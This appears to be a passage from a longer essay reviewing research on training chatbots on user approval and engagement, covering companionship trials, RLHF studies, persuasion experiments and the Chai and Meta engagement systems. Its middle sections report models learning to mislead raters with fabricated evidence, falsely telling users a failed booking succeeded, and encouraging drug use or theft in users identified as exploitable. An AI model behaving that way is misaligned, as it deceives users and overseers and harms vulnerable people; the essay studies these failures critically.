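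Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler, but a participant could have undone them by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. When the researchers simulated such requests, friendliness shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale in models that relied on instructions, but by less than a quarter of a point in the steered model. In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the model more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

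The model's score on tests of sycophancy also rose with the dose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though both λ values are slightly outside the range used in the trial. Participants who got a friendlier chatbot therefore probably got a more sycophantic one, and the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. They talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 90% finished.

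After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful they found it. At the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (positive λ) scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the reserved versions (negative λ). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by an average of 0.17 points per session while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more of the narrowing came from people warming to the reserved versions.

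Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run. Developers typically collect these preferences after a single interaction, when relationship-seeking has an advantage of 11 points rather than 4.

Suppose individual ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 points. If a developer compared ratings from the first day, the friendly version would be rated higher 62% of the time, and its reward would be 0.50 points higher. With ratings from the last day, it would be rated higher 54.5% of the time, and its reward would be 0.18 points higher. With β = 0.1, a model that began equally likely to be friendly or reserved would end up friendly about 146 times as often as reserved if trained on the first-day labels, but only about 6 times as often if trained on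 the last-day labels.

Waiting a month to collect labels would therefore weaken the preference for friendliness but not reverse it. Asking about helpfulness instead would have a larger effect, because participants never found the friendly versions clearly more helpful than the reserved ones. Labels based on helpfulness would have favoured neither, even on the first day.

Participants also disliked too much friendliness. They rated the model most engaging at about λ = 0.5 and less engaging at λ = 1, so training on these ratings wouldn't push a model to become ever more effusive. But their attachment to the model and interest in future AI companionship also peaked at about λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model scored 0.28.

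### Attachment without a health benefit

The researchers measured separation distress by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. They also asked how connected to the AI and how understood by it participants felt. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with the friendly versions than with the reserved ones, and perceived understanding was 10 points higher.

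Separation distress and perceived understanding moved in opposite directions over time. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, again slightly faster with friendlier versions.

Kirk and colleagues compare this with a distinction from addiction research between liking a thing and wanting more of it. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, while 45% came to both want and like it more. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a reserved one, one more person came to want the AI more but like it less. This is far from clinical addiction, and a little sadness at the end of a month of daily conversations may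 be harmless. But the pattern makes a user's return a poorer pseudo-label, because users may come back to a chatbot they enjoy less than they used to.

People who used a friendly version for a month also placed the AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though participants on average still saw it as more of a tool. Their belief that AI systems are actually conscious was about 5 points stronger than that of people who had used a reserved version. There was no clear difference after a single conversation. Long use of a friendly chatbot may therefore make people more likely to assume that its replies reflect concern. If current systems have no such concern, experienced users could be worse raters than newcomers in this respect.

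To see whether the conversations helped people, the researchers gave standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The friendly and reserved groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects of friendliness over the month.

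These results don't show whether talking to the AI was better than not talking to it, since both groups talked to it every weekday. For that comparison, Kirk and colleagues used a separate study in which 1,506 people had one conversation, then none for a month. People who had spent the month on emotional topics were in no better emotional health than people who had discussed such topics once. Those who had spent it debating policy were slightly better off than people who had debated policy once. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken time from something more useful without doing direct harm. They recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't assign people to them at random, so this evidence is weaker.

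People's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with the friendly versions than with the reserved ones, although this benefit faded over the month. A thumbs-up given right after a conversation would have accurately reflected their better mood, but it would have been a poor guide to their health four weeks later.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with one of the three versions of their chatbot or had no assigned chatbot. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than people with the neutral version did, and the feeling grew over time. Kirk and colleagues found a decline, but they measured the feeling differently. They asked once a week and included a question about feeling connected, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation whether the AI had understood the user.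 The underlying models and the topics also differed, so it is hard to say which differences mattered.

The two trials' results are more consistent on later effects. Users of the sycophantic version felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral version did, and spent about as much time with other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot may have made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. The effect is small, and they had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

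### Studies that disagree about loneliness

Some experiments find that companion chatbots make people less lonely. In "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness" (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after a short session with a chatbot. Loneliness fell about as much as it did after a conversation with another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. In another study, the chatbot reduced loneliness repeatedly over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit, and people had expected less relief than they got. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that some studies find social support from AI unfulfilling, while others find that people respond to it in meaningful ways.

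In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not at the end.

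Replika users who considered the chatbot more human gave it more credit for improving their relationships with family and friends, and by the last day the correlation was 0.71. But they did no better on the separate scale of social health. Either the scale missed a real improvement or people mistook a pleasant relationship with the chatbot for progress in their other relationships. If a developer had asked users whether Replika was good for their social lives, the answers would have depended heavily on how human it seemed to them.

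With only 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations and would often have missed a smaller one. It is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a modest one.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a bigger trial, which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues described in "How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use" (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day, by text or with one of two voices, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but somewhat less emotional dependence. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to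 be lonelier and to socialize less.

Guingrich and Graziano point out that that trial had no control group without a chatbot. It can compare voice with text, but it can't show how the participants would have fared during the month without ChatGPT. The researchers also didn't decide how long each person would talk beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

Surveys cannot easily separate the effects of using a chatbot from differences that already existed between users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, questioned 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Users who said they mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than the others, especially if they used the service intensively or confided a lot in it. But heavier use in general went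 with higher wellbeing. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot, so some of them may have been unhappy before they started.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) goes further by surveying Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. It links sustained companionship with less contact with people and, through that, with lower wellbeing. Following the same users helps establish what came first, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, both reduced their contact with people and made them unhappy. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it is reliable only if its assumptions about the people who dropped out are right.

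These studies made different comparisons, and this accounts for much of their apparent disagreement:

| Study | Comparison | Length | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A human partner, videos and other activities | One session, with a further study lasting a week | Loneliness before and after a session | Less lonely after the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Three weeks | Loneliness and social health | No significant difference |
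| Kirk and colleagues | Reserved versions of the same model | Four weeks | Emotional and social health | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Four weeks | Loneliness, socializing and dependence | Small differences, with heavier users lonelier |
| Zhang and colleagues | Users with other purposes | One survey | Self-reported wellbeing | Lower among companionship users |

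The conflict between De Freitas and colleagues and the longer trials probably comes mostly from differences in how long the studies ran and what they measured. A chatbot could relieve the woman's loneliness for an hour every evening without making her less lonely overall. If a developer judged the chatbot by her answer ten minutes after each chat, it would look successful every time. A questionnaire about her life in general might show no change after a month, and both answers could be true. The temporary relief would still be worth having, as it is when painkillers ease a bad back.

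The control group matters because nearly any absorbing activity might take someone's mind off being alone. De Freitas and colleagues included videos as a comparison, and these helped less than the chatbot did. In the Replika trial, the word games may themselves have helped people, so Replika could have helped too, even though the trial found no difference between it and Wordle.

### What a health scale can't settle

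None of this shows that the participants' chatbots were not their friends. A real friend can fail to improve someone's health or even make it worse. If Ruth's marriage broke down and the woman spent a month of evenings comforting her, the woman's wellbeing might well fall, but Ruth would still be her friend. A counterfeit friend can also do someone good. Clara's letters may have cheered the woman up every week for ten years, and that would have counted in Clara's favour on a wellbeing scale.

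A new human friend probably also wouldn't have done much better in these trials. People seldom become close by talking for ten minutes a day for three or four weeks, and none of the longer trials had a comparison group that talked to a person for the same amount of time. De Freitas and colleagues included human partners, but only for a single short session, and the chatbot did about as well as they did. A chatbot's failure to improve someone's social health in a month would be stronger evidence against it if a human stranger had succeeded.

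Participants in the trials also talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked and paid them to, whereas the woman with the bad week wanted comfort that evening. People who choose a companion can pick a character they like, talk to it only when they feel the need, and stop if it bores them. About a quarter of respondents to the second Character.AI survey had given up chatbots altogether. Choosing to use a chatbot might therefore do more good than being assigned one. It might also do more harm, because the people most eager to use one may be those with the fewest friends, and no one limits their sessions to ten minutes.

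## Training experiments that use approval as the reward

In the trials of explanation and companionship, participants' ratings didn't affect the replies. A few research teams have trained models on approval, or on a close substitute for it, and checked whether the models became better or only more convincing.

### Answers that raters accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks with known right answers to compare what raters approved with what was correct. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. In the second, a model wrote a Python program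 for a competition-style problem, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

Live ratings would have cost too much to train on, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the questions they tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments from an earlier study. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models. For the programs, a pilot study had shown that raters usually ran only two or three simple tests, so a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, which has about 34 per problem. People then judged the models' work from before and after training:

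| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

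Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. After training on the earlier verdicts, raters did worse than chance.

Raters caught a smaller share of the wrong answers after training, as the argument about adverse selection predicts. The share fell from 59% to 35% on the questions with the first reward model and from about 70% to 52% on the programs. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

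The raters' comments suggest that the question-answering model, which had always made up evidence, made up better evidence after training, including convincing statistics, and stopped drifting from one answer to another halfway through an argument. They also suggest that the programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely on their tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and had a clear structure in which a rater could find the mistake. The later one passed only 26.8%, but its code was tangled and it passed every test the rater wrote.

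### The same training with accurate labels

Optimizing for any reward might have caused this, so Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an accurate reward, which a model earned only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. With this reward, correctness rose, and approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers still increased, but much less than before, so most of the damage came from the flawed reward.

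The programming comparison is better controlled, because its two rewards differ only in how many tests they include. In the question-answering comparison, the accurate reward also did not depend on the argument, so the model gained nothing by arguing well. Its arguments stayed weak, and raters often said they were unsure even though more of its answers were right. A developer choosing between the trained models by approval would have picked the misleading one.

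### When the model can't know the answer

The question-answering result hasn't held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the original code that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut each passage to its first few hundred words, which the critics estimate left the model without enough information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

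Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but the newer model or the prompts removed some of the original effect.

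Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had withheld the passage deliberately because raters who are short of time can't check long documents, and many companies still truncate text in training. A commenter answered that readers had taken the original experiment for a natural one. This objection is fair, since the paper presented its method as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages.

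The critique doesn't refute all of the evidence. The critics didn't repeat the human study, in which raters did have the passage and still accepted more wrong answers. They also didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and that its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

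This is encouraging for explanations. A model can correctly explain why the sky is blue, and a reward model can learn enough physics to check the answer, so the boy's question is closer to the repaired experiment than to the original. The original experiment is a better comparison for friendship. If the chatbot has no concern for the woman with the bad week, it is like the model that has lost the passage, and training can improve only the warmth of its replies.

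*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about marketplace advice, training also made all four forms of misleading language that the paper measures much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, from about 4% for paltering to about 10% for weasel words. Ratings rose even though readers could have spotted some of these flaws, such as weasel words, by looking for them.

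### Users who reward bad advice

Micah Carroll, one of the three critics, had earlier helped lead a study of training on feedback from users instead of paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small language model talk with users simulated by language models. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process.

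In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and wanted encouragement. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first gave sensible advice. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging them and sometimes explaining how to do it.

In the booking setting, a user asked for a flight or another ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, much like the hidden installation failure in the theory of partial observation. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to suggest that the weather made the trip a bad idea. Ratings would presumably have been lower if they had been collected after users discovered that they had no ticket.

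Because not every user of a therapy chatbot rewards bad advice, Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixed population, most of whom rated advice sensibly. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the others good advice.

So few users can matter if the chatbot can identify them. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with an exploitable user and loses one with anyone else. If 200 of 10,000 users are exploitable, giving everyone harmful replies would lose 9,600 points. But suppose some trait, such as calling the chatbot "my only friend", appears in 90% of the exploitable users and 1% of the others. Giving harmful replies only to users with that trait would reach 180 exploitable users and 98 others, for a gain of 82 points. If the trait appeared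 in 5% of the others, it would pick out 490 of them, and the policy would lose 310 points. With 2% of users exploitable, targeting gains points only if the trait is more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else.

The simulation matters most for this finding. A language model wrote the users' backgrounds, with instructions to make the exploitable users gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others independent. The clues were therefore probably much clearer than those in a real person's opening message. The finding still held when the descriptions shown to the chatbot left out these users' gullibility. A companion chatbot that stores months of conversation might also collect many weak clues that together amount to a strong one. Annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

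The simulated users also approved of bad advice because the researchers had set them up to do so, so the experiment can show what training does with such feedback, but not how many people give it. In another setting, users always enjoy the harmful thing they try, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for their conclusions to matter. They note that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful. For evidence from people, they cited Wen and colleagues, but Carroll and his co-authors have since undermined that study's question-answering result. OpenAI's trouble with an overly agreeable ChatGPT in 2025 is better evidence that user feedback can go wrong outside a simulation.

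The booking result depends less on whether the users are realistic. No user can see an error the software doesn't display, and most people would rather hear that their flight is booked.

Two remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. They first mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour, since with 2% of users exploitable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking people out of their trips, which the filter was less likely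 to catch.

### Training for persuasion

Raters approve a wrong answer when its argument persuades them, so experiments on persuasion are relevant to training on approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. They measured how far each person's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

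They also optimized some models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. This small loss in accuracy came from a small amount of optimization. Models that their developers had already trained extensively became only about 0.6 points more persuasive, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

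Another comparison found a much larger loss of accuracy. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the cause was probably something in their later training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, and there is no reason to assume it was aiming for persuasion.

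Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered much more than their accuracy. Selection for persuasion therefore favoured replies with more claims, and a model that has to keep making claims presumably runs out of accurate ones. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. Multiplying these figures gives between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

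*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, tested newer models against experts. The team paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to prepare, but the AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to AI increased the average gift by about 21p, while talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7p.

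The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from how much it could write. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with practically no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people's ratings of how much they had learned from it fell by nearly 12 points out of 100.

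Those ratings are similar to the ones a developer might use to train a tutor, but they did not reflect accuracy. False claims were as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as true claims were. People were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when a larger share of its claims was false (the correlation was 0.05). The models were instructed to persuade but were not trained on the ratings, so this is evidence only about what such training would reward. It would reward a talkative tutor whether or not the tutor was truthful. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

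In September 2026 the researchers asked participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Measuring on the day overstated the lasting effect, as it did with the friendly chatbots that people liked less after a month.

### What is in preference data

Developers would benefit from knowing what raters reward before training a model on their choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying this and applies it to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

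The method turns each reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other for every pair of replies. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable parts, learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model reads examples and describes each feature in plain words, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

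These features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Much of what a reward model learns is therefore simple enough to write down, although neither predictor comes close to predicting every choice.

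Many of the features concern presentation. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In an Anthropic dataset, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse. A tutor trained on those labels might learn to sound confident even when its answers were uncertain. But raters' preferences differ across datasets. In PRISM, which has many conversations about contentious topics, definite opinions lost votes. Jokes helped on Reddit but hurt in Anthropic's data, so a developer who pools datasets may be training on contradictory labels.

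A feature can also mislead a reward model when the raters made no mistake. In one dataset, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Political opposition probably doesn't explain this, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues found that the most likely explanation was that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

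The method can only find differences that show up in the text, and it measures association, not cause.

The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which did 31 percentage points worse. Many were refusals of toxic requests, and the winning reply had often complied. A refusal would win about 34.5% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched reply, and a reward model would score it 0.64 points lower.

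Movva and colleagues tried to repair these labels without collecting new votes. They picked out the pairs where the feature was strongest and swapped the labels, so that the refusal became the chosen reply. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer only 8.9% of the time in a test where guessing would score 25%. A fairly small correction of 1,000 swaps raised its score to 46.2%, with no clear loss on mathematics or following instructions.

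The repair worked because the fault was visible in the text and the researchers already had a view about which reply was better. The same approach should work on the sea answer, since a developer with a physics book could find every reply that gives the sea as the cause and mark it as rejected. The developer could also swap the labels on replies in which a chatbot claims to have worried about the woman all day, which would discourage the claim but couldn't teach the chatbot to worry.

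Movva and colleagues also didn't go on to train a chatbot against the repaired reward model. The booking assistant began talking people out of their trips at that stage, after a filter had removed its false confirmations.

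## Companion chatbots trained on user ratings and engagement

Companies that run companion apps have been training their chatbots on users' reactions for years. Customers talk to a chatbot that plays a friend, a mentor or an invented character, and anything a customer does after a reply can become a label that affects which replies later customers see. Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts of what they optimized and how much it rose.

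### Chai's three labels

Chai's app was an early example of a companion chatbot trained on data from its users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) write that paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, and that annotators find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. They instead used pseudo-labels, which cost nothing because users were already producing them.

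A chatbot's reply can be labelled good by one of three rules. The first counts a reply as good if the user sends at least K more messages after it. The second counts it as good if the user doesn't regenerate it. The third counts it as good if the user rates it at or above a chosen number of stars, on a scale of one to four. The app asks for stars on only 5% of replies, but the other two signals are plentiful. Chai Research reported 14 million regenerated replies and 6 million ended chats a day in a blog post.

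Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister had talked it over on such an app. In this table, 1 marks a reply as good and 0 marks it as bad:

| The chatbot's reply | What she did next | Chat continues (K = 1) | Chat continues (K = 2) | Not regenerated | Both (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what had happened | Wrote back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggested her sister had a point | Asked for a different reply | – | – | 0 | 0 |
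| Told her she had done nothing wrong | Wrote back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asked if her sister was jealous of her | Wrote back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remarked that she seemed to miss her sister | Wrote back | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggested phoning her sister | Closed the app and phoned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The second reply dropped out of the chat when she replaced it, so only the regeneration rule covers it.)

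The combined label rejects the three replies a good friend might have given, and accepts the one that flattered her and the one that made her suspicious of her sister. If she had closed the app because the last reply was dull, its 0 would have been right, and dull replies probably end many chats. But the label is 0 whatever her reason for leaving, so a reward model can't learn the difference from it.

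Chai's reward model was a small language model that read the end of the conversation and a candidate reply, then estimated the probability that the reply would receive a 1. The chatbot was a larger model that the researchers fine-tuned on novels, because ordinary conversational data made it bland. Chai used best-of-N selection with four candidates.

In a later interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said the app now draws 16 candidate replies. If the reward model predicts that the user won't answer a reply, he said, "don't bother sending it". Drawing more candidates strengthens the selection. If 10% of the chatbot's candidate replies suggest that a sister is jealous, and the reward model always ranks those replies first, the user will see one 34% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time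 with 16.

### What Chai's live tests measured

Chai tested the reward models by randomly giving some users filtered replies and others unfiltered ones, usually for about twelve hours. Irvine and colleagues report that filtering made conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in their detailed results is 54%. About 17 percentage points of that gain came from a different version of the chatbot.

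The tests of retention lasted a month and used groups of at least 10,000 new users. Retention here means the share of new users who were still using the chatbot on day 30. The gains are relative to a group with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The chat continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
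| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way. If 10 in every 100 new users would have stayed without a reward model, about 13 would have stayed with the best one.

The label that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back. Chai normally used conversation length to choose which reward models to test for a month, and by that standard the regeneration label would have looked almost useless. Length is also affected by things unrelated to what the chatbot writes. For example, conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed replies by one second.

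Star ratings helped least. About 84% of them were four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Models that predicted ratings of at least two or three stars lengthened them by about 9 to 10%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones.

Chai didn't report how lonely its users were, how they slept, how much they saw their friends, or whether they were glad to have spent the time. Somebody who sent one bored message on day 30 counted towards retention as much as somebody who had found comfort. If the woman made up with her sister and stopped using the app because she no longer needed it, her leaving would lower retention.

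Beauchamp told Latent Space that the company later cut its feedback loop from 30 days to about three hours by having 5,000 users rate each new model. This let five researchers test at least 100 models a week. The faster ratings were also closer to first impressions, which overstated the appeal of friendly chatbots in the four-week trial.

### Meta's model of heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used heart reactions as a training signal for Meta AI, a general assistant that some people use for company. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

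Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right about 99.9% of the time without learning anything. The researchers therefore built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. A missing heart is weak evidence that a user disliked a reply, since most people don't react even to replies they like. Hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave one as they ended a conversation.

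Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on one for safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million messages from real users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
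| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The 9.7% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

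Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These are percentages of a reward score whose zero point is arbitrary, so the differences between the scores are more meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline. If two typical replies differed by that much, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

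The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye too much. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because people give hearts when a pleasant conversation is ending. The model began ending conversations before users had finished. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day, and it kept saying goodbye as they typed more. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

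In one of Meta's published comparisons, which resembles the woman's bad week, a user told the chatbot that their day was going badly. The baseline reply offered to listen and asked what was on their mind. The reply that scored higher for predicted hearts dropped the question, added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. The list might help someone in a crisis, but most people would expect a friend to ask what happened.

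Chai's continuation label penalizes whatever the chatbot said just before the user left, whereas Meta's hearts reward a warm farewell. The suggestion that the woman phone her sister would have received a 0 from Chai and perhaps a heart from Meta, but neither label would have depended on whether phoning was good for her.

### What the 0.95 correlation shows

Before training on users' heart reactions, Han and colleagues checked whether their reward model could predict them. For each of ten versions of Meta's chatbot, they averaged the reward model's scores for replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions when Meta tested the versions on users.

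The result is impressive, although with only ten versions the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. Before anyone has used a new version, a company could use the model to predict whether it will get more hearts.

But the correlation compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, and neither measures friendship. Suppose the woman gives hearts to Ruth's letters and Clara's equally often, although only Ruth is fond of her. A perfect predictor of her hearts would score the two penfriends the same, and its correlation with her reactions would still be 1.

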